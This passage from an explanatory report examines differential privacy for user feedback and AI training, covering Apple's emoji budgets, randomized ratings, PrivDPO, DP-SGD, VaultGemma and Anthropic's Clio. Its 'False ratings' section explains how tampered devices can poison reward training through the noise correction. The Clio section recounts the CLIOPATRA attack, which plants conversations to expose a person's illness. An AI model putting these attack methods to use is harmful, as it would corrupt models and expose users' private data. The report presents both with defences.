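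The result also depends on who does the shuffling. *Differentially Private Triangle and 4-Cycle Counting in the Shuffle Model* (2022) explains the usual assumption that the shuffler and the company do not collude. Apple removes the identifiers on its own servers, so it is both the shuffler and the company. Shuffling can then protect people from an analyst or a thief who sees only the mixed reports, but against Apple as a whole, the budget for an emoji report is still 4. An independent shuffler would solve this problem, as long as users trusted it not to share what it knew with Apple.

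Privacy losses still add up after shuffling. Six months of daily emoji reports, each with an ε of 0.17, come to about 30, which is high but far below 720. Ted's list includes a similar case, Google's phone keyboard Gboard, which collects new words with a local ε of 10 and a central ε of 0.32. The 0.32 is for one word, and each person can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days, for a total of about 19.

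### Making budgets public

In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry", where organizations would list their budgets and other design choices. An early version appeared in 2024, and a fuller one in September 2025. *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes a prototype listing 21 systems, tested with 16 people who build or evaluate such systems. The testers thought better of organizations that disclosed more, and judged ε together with the unit of privacy. They also worried that an entry might attract regulators' attention, and that popular but poor choices might become the standard.

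The live registry includes Apple and Microsoft, which supplied their own details, according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*. In *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, a draft by Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025), the US standards body NIST has proposed hosting the registry. Howarth's *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (February 2026) gave a target of about August for the NIST version, but it is unclear whether NIST met it. Under his plan, editors would check that entries were complete but not assess the systems' quality, so a company could register a privacy budget of 16 a day without anyone having to approve it.

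NIST has also published advice on judging companies' claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which was completed in March 2025. In an earlier draft, NIST (2023) advised readers to consider ε and the unit of privacy together, then check the code, the security of the data and which parties users have to trust. It described the draft as a first step towards standards and certification, which would spare ordinary users from having to interpret ε. When it announced the final version, NIST quoted Howarth as saying there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness.

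### Could Apple have used smaller budgets?

An opposing commentary, IAPP's *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, argued that a strongly private setting would have made Apple's data useless. That is an exaggeration for common emoji. Lowering ε from 4 to 1 would raise the typical error in a count from a million reports from 430 to about 2,000. Apple could still estimate the count for an emoji that made up 1% of reports as 10,000, give or take about 2,000, which is accurate enough to be usable. Recovering the lost accuracy would take about 22 times as many reports. Lowering ε from 8 to 1 for websites would take about 200 times as many reports to maintain accuracy.

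The commentary's case is stronger on lifetime totals, because even an ε of 1 a day adds up to 365 in a year. Keeping the total low means collecting much less from each person or having devices reuse stored answers, as Chrome did. But a company with enough users can collect less from each and still get plenty of data. If 365 million devices each sent one report a year, the company would still receive an average of a million reports a day.

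The daily renewal is therefore harder to defend than the noise in any one report. The complaint about secrecy was also fair in 2017, when people had to decide whether to take part without knowing the budgets. McSherry's word "pointless" is too strong for emoji data, since a single report reveals little and Apple said it could not link reports. But people still have to trust Apple if the noise protects them only while Apple keeps their reports unlinked.

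## Can a rating be randomized on the device and still train a model?

A rating can be randomized on the device and still train a model if the company collects several times as many ratings as it would otherwise need and takes only a few from each person. A thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers, is a single bit, so the device can hide it with randomized response, which flips the bit with a known probability. Because the company knows that probability, it can correct the training for the false reports. In experiments at ε = 1, some models learned almost as much from randomized choices as from true ones. But the noise hides only the user's opinion, and the company still sees the question and the answer.

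### Correcting for false reports

Suppose a user sees two answers and picks one. The device sends the true choice with probability

α = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite choice the rest of the time. About 73% of reports are true at ε = 1, 62% at ε = 0.5 and 52% at ε = 0.1.

If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, only about 68% of the reports at ε = 1 will favour A. A reward model trained on these reports without correction will score A only 0.8 points above B, when people's true choices imply a gap of 2.2. It may still rank A first, but developers often add several rewards together with fixed weights, as Han and colleagues did with hearts, helpfulness and safety, and a reward whose scores have shrunk has less effect on the total.

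Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, correct for this by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let Δ be the reward model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. Let z be +1 if the report favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second. The ordinary loss is ℓ(z) = −log σ(zΔ), and the corrected one is

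[ α ℓ(z) − (1 − α) ℓ(−z) ] / (2α − 1)

(They leave out the division by 2α − 1, which affects only the scale.) If the true choice is t, the report is t with probability α and −t with probability 1 − α. The average of the expression in square brackets is therefore

α[ α ℓ(t) − (1 − α) ℓ(−t) ] + (1 − α)[ α ℓ(−t) − (1 − α) ℓ(t) ] = (2α − 1) ℓ(t)

The terms in ℓ(−t) cancel, and α² − (1 − α)² equals 2α − 1. Dividing by 2α − 1 leaves ℓ(t), the loss for the true choice.

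For example, suppose the reward model scores the first answer one point higher than the second, and the user prefers the first. The loss for the true choice is 0.31. At ε = 1, the corrected loss is −0.27 if the report is true and 1.90 if it is false. The report is true with probability 73% and false with probability 27%, so the corrected loss averages 0.31.

Unlike the ordinary loss, which is never negative, the corrected loss has no lower limit. A large model that trains on the same reports many times could keep lowering it by memorizing them, including the false ones. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by limiting the size of the reward model's parameters. In practice, a developer could cap the scores or use each report only once.

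The model can also be trained to predict the report instead of the true choice. A report favours the first answer with probability ασ(Δ) + (1 − α)σ(−Δ), and training can fit this probability directly, with a loss that stays above zero. Chowdhury and colleagues could prove that this works, but only for ε above a certain threshold, which means weaker privacy. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) later proved guarantees for it at any ε, using a different measure of success, in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*.

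### How many more ratings does it take?

To estimate the true share of thumbs-up ratings from the reported share Y, the company calculates (Y − (1 − α)) / (2α − 1). This correction makes the estimate right on average, but dividing by 2α − 1 magnifies the random error in Y. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings, so when thumbs-up and thumbs-down are equally common, the company needs about 1/(2α − 1)² times as many ratings to be as accurate as it would be without randomization.

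The table also gives the number of ratings needed for a common product test, which checks whether a new version has raised the share of thumbs-up ratings from 80% to 81%:

| ε | True reports | Growth in ratings needed, if ups and downs are equally common | Ratings per version to detect a rise from 80% to 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 1 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 | 53,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 | 170,000 |
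| 0.5 | 62% | 17 | 640,000 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 400 | 16 million |

The last column uses the standard formula for comparing two shares:

n = 7.85 · [ q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂) ] / (q₁ − q₂)²

Here q₁ and q₂ are the expected shares of "up" reports for the two versions. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Without noise, the shares are 0.80 and 0.81, and n is about 25,000. At ε = 1, the shares become 0.639 and 0.643, so the gap shrinks from one percentage point to less than half a point, and n rises to about 170,000. This nearly sevenfold increase is larger than the 4.7-fold increase from the smaller gap alone because the flips also move the shares closer to 50%, where random variation is greatest.

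If users rate 1% of answers, 170,000 ratings require 17 million answers per version. A popular assistant could produce that many quickly, but a small company's might never do so. At ε = 0.1, the test would require about 1.6 billion answers per version.

This calculation assumes that the company is allowed to know who rated an answer, but not what rating they gave. To hide whether someone rated at all, the device would have to send a report for every answer, and the noise would then swamp the few real ratings, as in the earlier example with hearts.

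A cleverer method could not avoid most of this cost. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simple reward model with d adjustable numbers trained on n randomized choices, the squared error is at least of the order of

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)² n)

The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the extra error from protecting privacy. The corrected loss achieves an error within a constant factor of this limit if the features and parameters have fixed bounds.

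A company that holds the true choices can make the extra error from privacy much smaller by adding noise once to the whole training calculation. The error then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of ratings, instead of 1/√n. With 100 times as many ratings, it falls to a hundredth of its size, compared with a tenth when the noise is added on the devices.

### Training on randomized choices

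*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the correction works. Its method, PrivDPO, adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. The company holds the true choices and randomizes each training update. The update usually pushes the model towards the preferred answer, somewhat harder than normal, but sometimes pushes it towards the rejected one.

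Jiang and colleagues present this as an alternative to flipping the labels. But if training uses each comparison once, as theirs does, the formulas give exactly the same updates as flipping the label and applying the corrected loss. The user's device could therefore flip the label with the same result. It also follows that the paper's comparison with plain flipping measures how much the correction helps.

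They trained three models on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of about 161,000 comparisons between assistant answers. For each held-out pair, they checked whether training had favoured the answer people preferred:

| Model | Training loss | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Uncorrected | 54.6% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Corrected | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Uncorrected | 58.6% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
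| Qwen2.5-3B | Corrected | 59.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Uncorrected | 59.0% | 62.7% | 66.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Corrected | 61.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

At ε = 1, the corrected models lost 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points to the noise, and the uncorrected models lost 3.5 to 4.5. At ε = 0.5, even the corrected models lost about five points. When GPT‑4.1 compared the models' written answers at ε = 0.5, it chose the corrected models' answers over those of models trained without noise 40% to 49% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

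The correction also helped larger models. It raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters from 55.5% to 65.2% at ε = 0.5. The pattern was similar on two other datasets, one of Reddit summaries and one of general instructions. Most figures come from a single run, although Jiang and colleagues report that repeated runs varied little.

The noise also stopped the finished models from revealing individual choices. Jiang and colleagues had an attacker guess which answer in a pair the annotator had preferred. Ordinary DPO improved the guesses by seven to ten percentage points more on training pairs than on unseen pairs, a sign of memorization. With PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, the difference was under one point.

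Randomizing on the device has a practical advantage over PrivDPO because the company never knows the true choices, so no later stage of training can leak them. Before DPO, developers usually fine-tune the model on the preferred answers. In PrivDPO, this would reveal the true choices before any noise was added, so Jiang and colleagues had to fine-tune on both answers equally instead.

### Weaker results with reward models

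Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on randomized choices and then used reinforcement learning. They penalized the model for moving too far from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They also lowered the scores of answers unlike those in the training data, because the reward model is less reliable on them, and lowered these scores more when there was more noise.

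They show that, for this method, n randomized choices are worth about (2α − 1)²n true ones. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness:

| Training | Equivalent number of true choices | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 53.8% |
| Private, ε = 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Private, ε = 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
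| Ordinary DPO, no noise | 38,821 | 70.4% |

At ε = 0.1, the feedback was useless. The gap of nearly ten points between ε = 2 and ordinary DPO is harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues did not run their own method without noise. The noise probably explains only part of the gap, since the reinforcement learning was also brief, with 500 rounds of 16 short answers.

They also designed a version that collects new comparisons as it trains, which is closer to how a deployed product works. It deliberately shows users some answers it is uncertain about. In theory, its mistakes accumulate very slowly, but it needs too much computation to be practical, so they did not test it.

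### Good and bad labels

The experiment closest to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is in *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It used about 60,000 prompts with eight answers each, and an automated scorer marked the best four as good and the rest as bad. In the simpler of the paper's two private methods, the device randomly flips labels, treating each one independently. Because moving one answer up or down the ranking can change two labels, each label gets half of the privacy budget.

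Their own method uses the full ranking on the device to choose which four answers to report as good. It makes most of its errors on middling answers and rarely mislabels the best or worst. They trained models on both kinds of labels with KTO, without correcting for the noise, and measured how often each model beat its starting version, averaged over four tests:

| Model | How the device adds noise | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | No noise |
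|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Independent flips | 48.0% | 51.1% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Using the ranking | 51.2% | 52.9% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Independent flips | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Using the ranking | 85.2% | 85.3% | 86.7% | 87.1% |

With independent flips at ε = 0.5, about 44% of the labels were wrong, yet Mistral-7B lost only three percentage points. A likely reason is that there were about 480,000 labels, which even at this noise level are about as informative as 7,400 true ones. The much smaller Qwen model, trained on the same labels, ended up slightly worse than it started.

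The privacy guarantee is weaker than these values of ε suggest, because it covers the position of only one answer in one list. For a whole ranking of eight answers, ε could be up to seven times as large, and each further list from the same person increases the total. Few users would rank eight answers anyway.

A company might also want to know why an answer failed. With K possible reasons, the device can send the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise send a random one of the rest. With four reasons at ε = 1, 48% of reports are true. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, used this method to train models to predict answers to the World Values Survey. For most of the privacy budgets they tested, it gave more accurate predictions than adding noise during training. But they randomized each group's median answer,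 so someone had to collect each person's true answer first.

Training in stages may recover some of the lost accuracy. In *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the model from one stage helps label the data for the next. The paper reports win rates up to 2.5 times those of ordinary randomized response at the same privacy budget.

### When one person rates many answers

Most of these results protect one rating or one list at a time, but people who rate one answer often rate others. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies guarantees that cover all of a person's ratings. If each person gives m ratings and the total budget is ε, the simplest solution is to randomize each rating with a budget of ε/m.

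More ratings from each person then make the result worse. Zhang and colleagues show that when m is large, the guaranteed error grows with √m, even though the company has more data. In one of their experiments, 1,800 users gave 50 ratings each. The (2α − 1)² rule shows roughly how many true ratings the reports would be worth if each device sent only some of them:

| Ratings sent per user | Total reports | Equivalent true ratings at ε = 3 | Equivalent true ratings at ε = 8 |
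|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,480 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 7,200 | 920 | 4,200 |
| 10 | 18,000 | 400 | 2,600 |
| 50 | 90,000 | 80 | 570 |

With a total privacy budget of 3, the company would learn about 18 times as much from one rating per user as from all 50. Even with a budget of 8, it would learn the most from about four ratings per user. The device would need to choose at random which ratings to send, because people who rate often may otherwise send mainly complaints.

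This limit matters less for a company with a huge number of users. If 100 million people each sent one rating at ε = 1, the reports would carry about as much information as 21 million unrandomized ratings, many more than any of these experiments used. But the company would need new ratings for each new model, and each time it asked the same people again, their total privacy loss would grow.

Zhang and colleagues designed a better method, but it requires users to trust the company with their true ratings. It averages each user's effect on the model and leaves out users whose averages are far from the rest. This lets it add less noise, and its error falls as people give more ratings. They tested it with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on film reviews and Reddit summaries, at ε = 3 and ε = 8. It beat randomized response on both tasks, but at ε = 3 every private method produced summaries that lost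 to the starting model's more than half the time. With Gemma, the new method's win rate rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8.

### The conversation remains visible

All these methods for training assistants provide only label privacy, which leaves the prompt and answers unprotected. Chowdhury and colleagues justify this by noting that prompts usually come from existing public collections. Jiang and colleagues give the example of annotators comparing summaries of public Reddit posts.

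Protecting only the rating is reasonable for paid annotators, but people who use an assistant write their own prompts. If someone asks about the side effects of chemotherapy and gives the answer a thumbs-down, randomizing the rating hides their dissatisfaction, but the prompt still reveals that they likely have cancer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting only the preference is insufficient when the prompts or answers are sensitive.

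The text can also reveal the opinion. If the user's next message is "No, that's the wrong drug", the company hardly needs the rating. Even without such a message, a company with a good reward model might be 95% sure that the user disliked the answer. The noise limits how much the report adds to that guess, but it can't undo what the company has already inferred from the text.

Randomized ratings are most useful when the company doesn't need private text, as in an A/B test. The company could also show volunteers two answers to a question it wrote itself and ask which they prefer. Only the volunteers' opinions would be private, and the company could still train a reward model on them. That model would learn less about the questions people ask in private. To learn from those questions, the company would have to protect the text as well, usually by adding noise during training on its servers.

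### False ratings

Randomized response also gives more influence to people who tamper with their reports. To correct for the noise at ε = 1, the company counts each "up" report as 1.58 thumbs-up ratings and each "down" report as −0.58. Because honest users' devices flip some ratings at random, a thumbs-up from them still counts as one on average, and a thumbs-down as zero. An attacker who alters the software to always send "up" adds 1.58 with every report.

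Suppose the true share of thumbs-up ratings is 80%, and altered devices that always send "up" produce 1% of the reports. The measured share would rise to 80.2% without noise, 80.8% at ε = 1 and 89.7% at ε = 0.1. To fake the one-point improvement in the earlier product test, attackers would need to send 5% of the reports without noise, 1.3% at ε = 1 and 0.1% at ε = 0.1.

The same problem affects training. Normally, a comparison has little effect if the model already predicts it with high probability. The corrected loss adds a constant push of 1/(e^ε − 1) in the direction of every report, regardless of the model's prediction. This is 0.58 at ε = 1 and 9.5 at ε = 0.1, while the push from the ordinary loss never exceeds 1. The extra pushes from honest reports tend to cancel out, but those from coordinated false reports add up. Attackers could do the most damage on topics with few ratings, where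 the company might not be able to tell an attack from noise.

Someone who clicks thumbs-up in the official app gets no extra influence, because the app randomizes their clicks too. One defence is therefore to check that reports come from unaltered software. Security chips in some devices can help confirm this, but requiring them would exclude people with older or modified devices. The device and the server could also choose the random flip together, using cryptography that prevents either from controlling the result and hides it from the server. Neither measure stops a crowd from giving ratings they don't mean.

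Limiting each account to a few reports helps with that and also protects users' privacy. It works only if accounts are hard to create in bulk, so the company may need to know more about who its users are. The company could also look for suspicious patterns. At ε = 1, a user who disliked 20 answers in a row would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of sending 20 "down" reports, so a device that does this is worth investigating. But the company can notice the pattern only if it links reports from the same device, which also makes that person's opinions easier to infer.

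A company can also compare the ratings with judgements from people it trusts, such as trained annotators, before updating a model. If the two disagree sharply, it can hold back the update without identifying the false reports. Using less noise would reduce the extra influence directly, but would weaken privacy for honest users.

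## What does private training on a company's servers protect, and at what cost?

Private training protects people from anyone who studies or attacks the finished model. The company adds noise during training so that no single conversation can change the model much. This protects the prompt and the answers as well as the rating, but not from the company, which holds the conversations throughout. How much performance is lost depends heavily on how much of the model learns from private data. A small private reward model has learned something useful under a strict privacy limit, while a language model that Google trained privately from scratch performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

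### How DP-SGD works

Models usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each training example, the software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each of the model's weights to reduce the error on that example. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and uses the result to adjust the weights slightly. An unusual conversation can have a very large gradient and so change the model in a recognizable way.

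Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, describe the private version, DP-SGD, as the standard method for large models. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of examples and calculate each one's gradient separately.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total.
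4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
5. Record the privacy loss, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

In symbols, one update is

θ_new = θ − (η/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + zC·N ]

Here θ is the list of weights, η the step size, B the batch size, gᵢ the gradient for example i and ‖gᵢ‖ its length. N is a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and z sets the amount of noise. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays the same. Adding or removing one example therefore changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

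When a reward model trains on rated conversations, each gradient depends on the prompt, the answers and the rating. Limiting the gradient protects all three, including the prompt and answers that randomizing the rating would leave unprotected.

Training can take thousands of updates, and adding up their privacy losses usually gives a total too large to be useful. Developers instead use a program called a privacy accountant, which uses the noise level, the number of updates and the chance that an example is in any given batch to calculate a tighter limit on the total loss. Cho and Sun started with a target privacy budget and used the software to calculate the noise level.

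### One conversation or one person?

DP-SGD protects whatever the developer treats as one example. Suppose each conversation is one example, with a guarantee of ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, and someone has rated answers in 50 conversations. The privacy losses add up, so the guarantee for that person weakens to ε = 25, which allows some results to be about 72 billion times as likely with their data as without it.

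DP-SGD normally comes with a small δ, which makes matters worse. For k conversations, δ grows to

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 for each conversation, the combined δ exceeds 1 at 23 conversations. Protection is then no longer guaranteed, although a more careful calculation might give a stronger guarantee.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* that most tests of private language models apply the privacy guarantee to each text, which protects people unevenly when some contribute more than others. They compared two ways to fix this in fine-tuning. With group privacy, the developer limits how many texts each person contributes and tightens the guarantee per text to match. If each person contributes at most five conversations, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per conversation gives ε = 0.5 per person. With user-wise DP-SGD, the software samples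 random users instead of random texts, combines each user's gradients into one and clips the result, which puts the same limit on how far each person can move the model, whether they contributed one conversation or 50.

Adding users helps much more than collecting more feedback from each one. In the method that Zhang and colleagues designed for users who rate many answers, the part of the error due to privacy is inversely proportional to n√m, where n is the number of users and m is the number of ratings from each. A million ratings from 10,000 people would therefore produce ten times as much of this error as a million ratings from a million people. The method protects only the ratings, not the text.

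### Protecting the reward model alone

Training an assistant from feedback usually takes two stages, and a company could add noise in both. Cho and Sun add it only while training the reward model. Differential privacy's post-processing property means that no calculation on a private result can weaken its guarantee unless the calculation uses the private data again. If the reward model is private, an assistant that depends on the conversations only through that model's scores has the same guarantee.

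Ideally, the new assistant would give each possible answer a to a prompt x the probability

π(a | x) = π₀(a | x) · e^(η r(x, a)) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the private reward model's score, η here sets how far the scores may change the starting model's behaviour, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z(x) would require scoring every possible answer, so Cho and Sun have the starting model write N answers and use the one with the highest score. In one example, a user asked for a company boss's phone number. With two or four answers to choose from, the system picked an invented number. With eight or more, it picked a refusal.

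The guarantee holds only if the later stage uses no private prompts. Choosing among N answers meets this condition, because the only prompt is the one the current user has just typed. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it needs a large supply of prompts. If the company took them from the rated conversations, the assistant would learn directly from text that the noise was supposed to protect. To avoid this, the company would need public prompts or its own, and a starting model that it had not already trained on the same conversations. It would then have to give up gains like those that Meta's character team got from training on recent users' prompts.

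Cho and Sun tested the method on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF comparisons, with 32,000 pairs for training and 8,000 for testing. They kept Google's Gemma-2B-IT model fixed and trained only a final layer of 2,049 numbers to turn its internal representation of a conversation into a score. For comparison, they trained the assistant itself privately, either with DPO or with a private reward model followed by a private version of reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each method scored the answer that people preferred above the other one:

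| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Noise in both stages | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Noise in the reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the first two methods learned very little. One reason is that they adjusted 102,400 parameters. DP-SGD adds noise to each one, and at the same settings the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is about seven times as long as for 2,049. The two-stage method also had to split the data in half. Clipping also distorts the gradients for training an assistant more, because they can be extremely large when an answer is improbable.

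The comparison is not quite fair, because Cho and Sun used the reward model's score for their own method but used the probability that the assistant would write each answer for the others. They did not measure whether people preferred the answers that their system finally chose. They also report no result without noise, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by protecting privacy. Quadrupling ε raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the fixed Gemma model limited accuracy more than the noise did. Jiang and colleagues got similar or higher accuracy on the same collection at ε = 1, but they used other models and more data, and protected only the choices.

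In simulations, adding noise only to the reward model was safest when the assistant had to stay close to its starting behaviour. With 1,000 comparisons at ε = 1, this approach achieved 57% of the possible improvement, while private DPO made the assistant much worse than before training. But with only 100 comparisons and more freedom to change, private DPO did better, because errors in the reward model then had a larger effect.

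### The cost in larger models

The best public evidence on whole language models comes from VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that Google released in 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest model with downloadable weights that anyone had trained privately from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with a δ of about one in 9 billion.

The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), about 750 English words. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. Text that filled five sequences would have a total ε of up to 10. Many conversations with an assistant are longer than 750 words, so a company that used this unit for feedback would protect short conversations better than long ones.

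VaultGemma scored well below Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and closer to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

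Not all of the gap is due to privacy, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. But the large loss on general knowledge makes sense, because DP-SGD limits what the model learns from anything that appears in few examples, whether it is a secret or an obscure fact. It would also limit what the model learns from a correction that only one user has made, even if the correction was right and important.

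To test whether private training reduced memorization, Sinha and colleagues gave each model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing for small differences. They detected no memorized passages in VaultGemma, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

Much of the expense came from the huge batches that private training needs. Across a billion weights, VaultGemma's noise (z = 0.61) had a total length of about 19,000 times the clipping limit. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences, so the noise was under 4% of the length of the largest possible sum of their clipped gradients. With a batch of 1,000 and the same z, the noise would have been about 19 times as long as the largest possible sum. Google used 2,048 of its AI chips and shortened the sequences to make such large batches practical.

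A company learning from feedback could start with a model trained on other data and add noise only while fine-tuning on users' conversations, so its model would probably lose less quality than VaultGemma did. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), an account of Google's software for private training, mentions that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. This shows that the method runs at that scale, but not how good the resulting models were. *JAX-Privacy* also warns that private training is hard to add correctly to existing software and hard to audit. If the noise were faulty, the model would still work normally, so users could not tell from using it that their data was poorly protected.

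### Extracting statistics instead of training

A company can also learn from conversations without training on them. If it finds out which topics its model handles badly, it can write its own prompts on those topics and pay annotators to judge the answers.

Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this kind of analysis. Claude summarizes each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and drops groups that are too small. Claude describes each remaining group, and an automated check looks for private information. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report that Clio reconstructed the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy. They found no groups with private data in an audit of 5,000 conversations.

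Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic let three outside research groups ask questions about samples of about 250,000 conversations each. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and totals. Early results from a group at Oxford linked Claude's refusals and disagreements to users pushing back, an implicit feedback signal that the group measured without reading any conversations. Anthropic warns, though, that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor.

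Clio has no mathematical privacy guarantee, and its privacy depends partly on language models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, run on artificial medical conversations. By planting their own conversations in the data, they got the published descriptions to reveal a targeted person's illness in up to 65% of cases, knowing only that person's age, gender and one symptom. The attack succeeded less often when the dataset was larger.

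Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that an outsider would not know the research question or sampling dates in advance, and that the planted conversations would have to be selected at random and pass several reviews. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit did not account for planted conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for small studies on secret dates, but it would weaken if the programme became large and routine.

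Differential privacy doesn't depend on such secrecy, because its limit holds whatever other conversations are in the data. At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) designed *Urania*, a differentially private counterpart to Clio. Urania adds noise when it groups the conversations and when it counts the size of each group. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample from each group, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a language model writes the group's description using only the most common keywords, not the conversations themselves.

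The noise removed many topics. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified version of Clio on the same public chat logs. Urania covered 72% of the simplified Clio's topics at a total privacy budget of ε = 17 across all steps, 46% at 14, 27% at 8 and 8% at 5. An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but this means little because both kinds scored under 1.4 out of 5 when rated separately.

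*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google system, loses less quality than Urania when the privacy budget is small. It uses a language model to pick keywords from each conversation, then keeps only those whose noisy counts pass a threshold. A language model proposes topics from the remaining keywords, and the system repeats the process within each topic. With a very small budget, few keywords remain, and the model relies on its general knowledge to suggest topics. The topics then become vaguer, whereas Urania's groups become nearly random. Cohen and colleagues found that CALLIOPE's topics matched known labels better than Urania's and had more accurate descriptions.

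Google has used Urania on real conversations with a much smaller budget. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. Someone with 50 conversations in the data would have a total of at most 2. Random sampling probably helped keep ε low, because most people's conversations were not in the sample. For example, analysing a random 1% of conversations at ε = 1.6 gives an ε of about 0.04 for the whole collection, as long as nobody knows which conversations were chosen.

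They found that people making images of the kind that spread on social media started again with nearly the same prompt about twice as often as they asked for a simple change. A company could use this kind of feedback to find where its model disappoints people. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of some measures, such as prompt length, and a table of percentages can't be used to train a reward model to predict which of two answers is better.

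### What stays on the servers

Noise added centrally protects only the calculation's output. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not address the risks of collecting conversations in one place. Anthropic's description of the threats its research programme guards against likewise leaves out server security and the company's general handling of user data.

Thieves, reviewers and courts can therefore still get the original text, whatever ε the company used in training. DP-SGD would have made no difference to the court order in the New York Times case.

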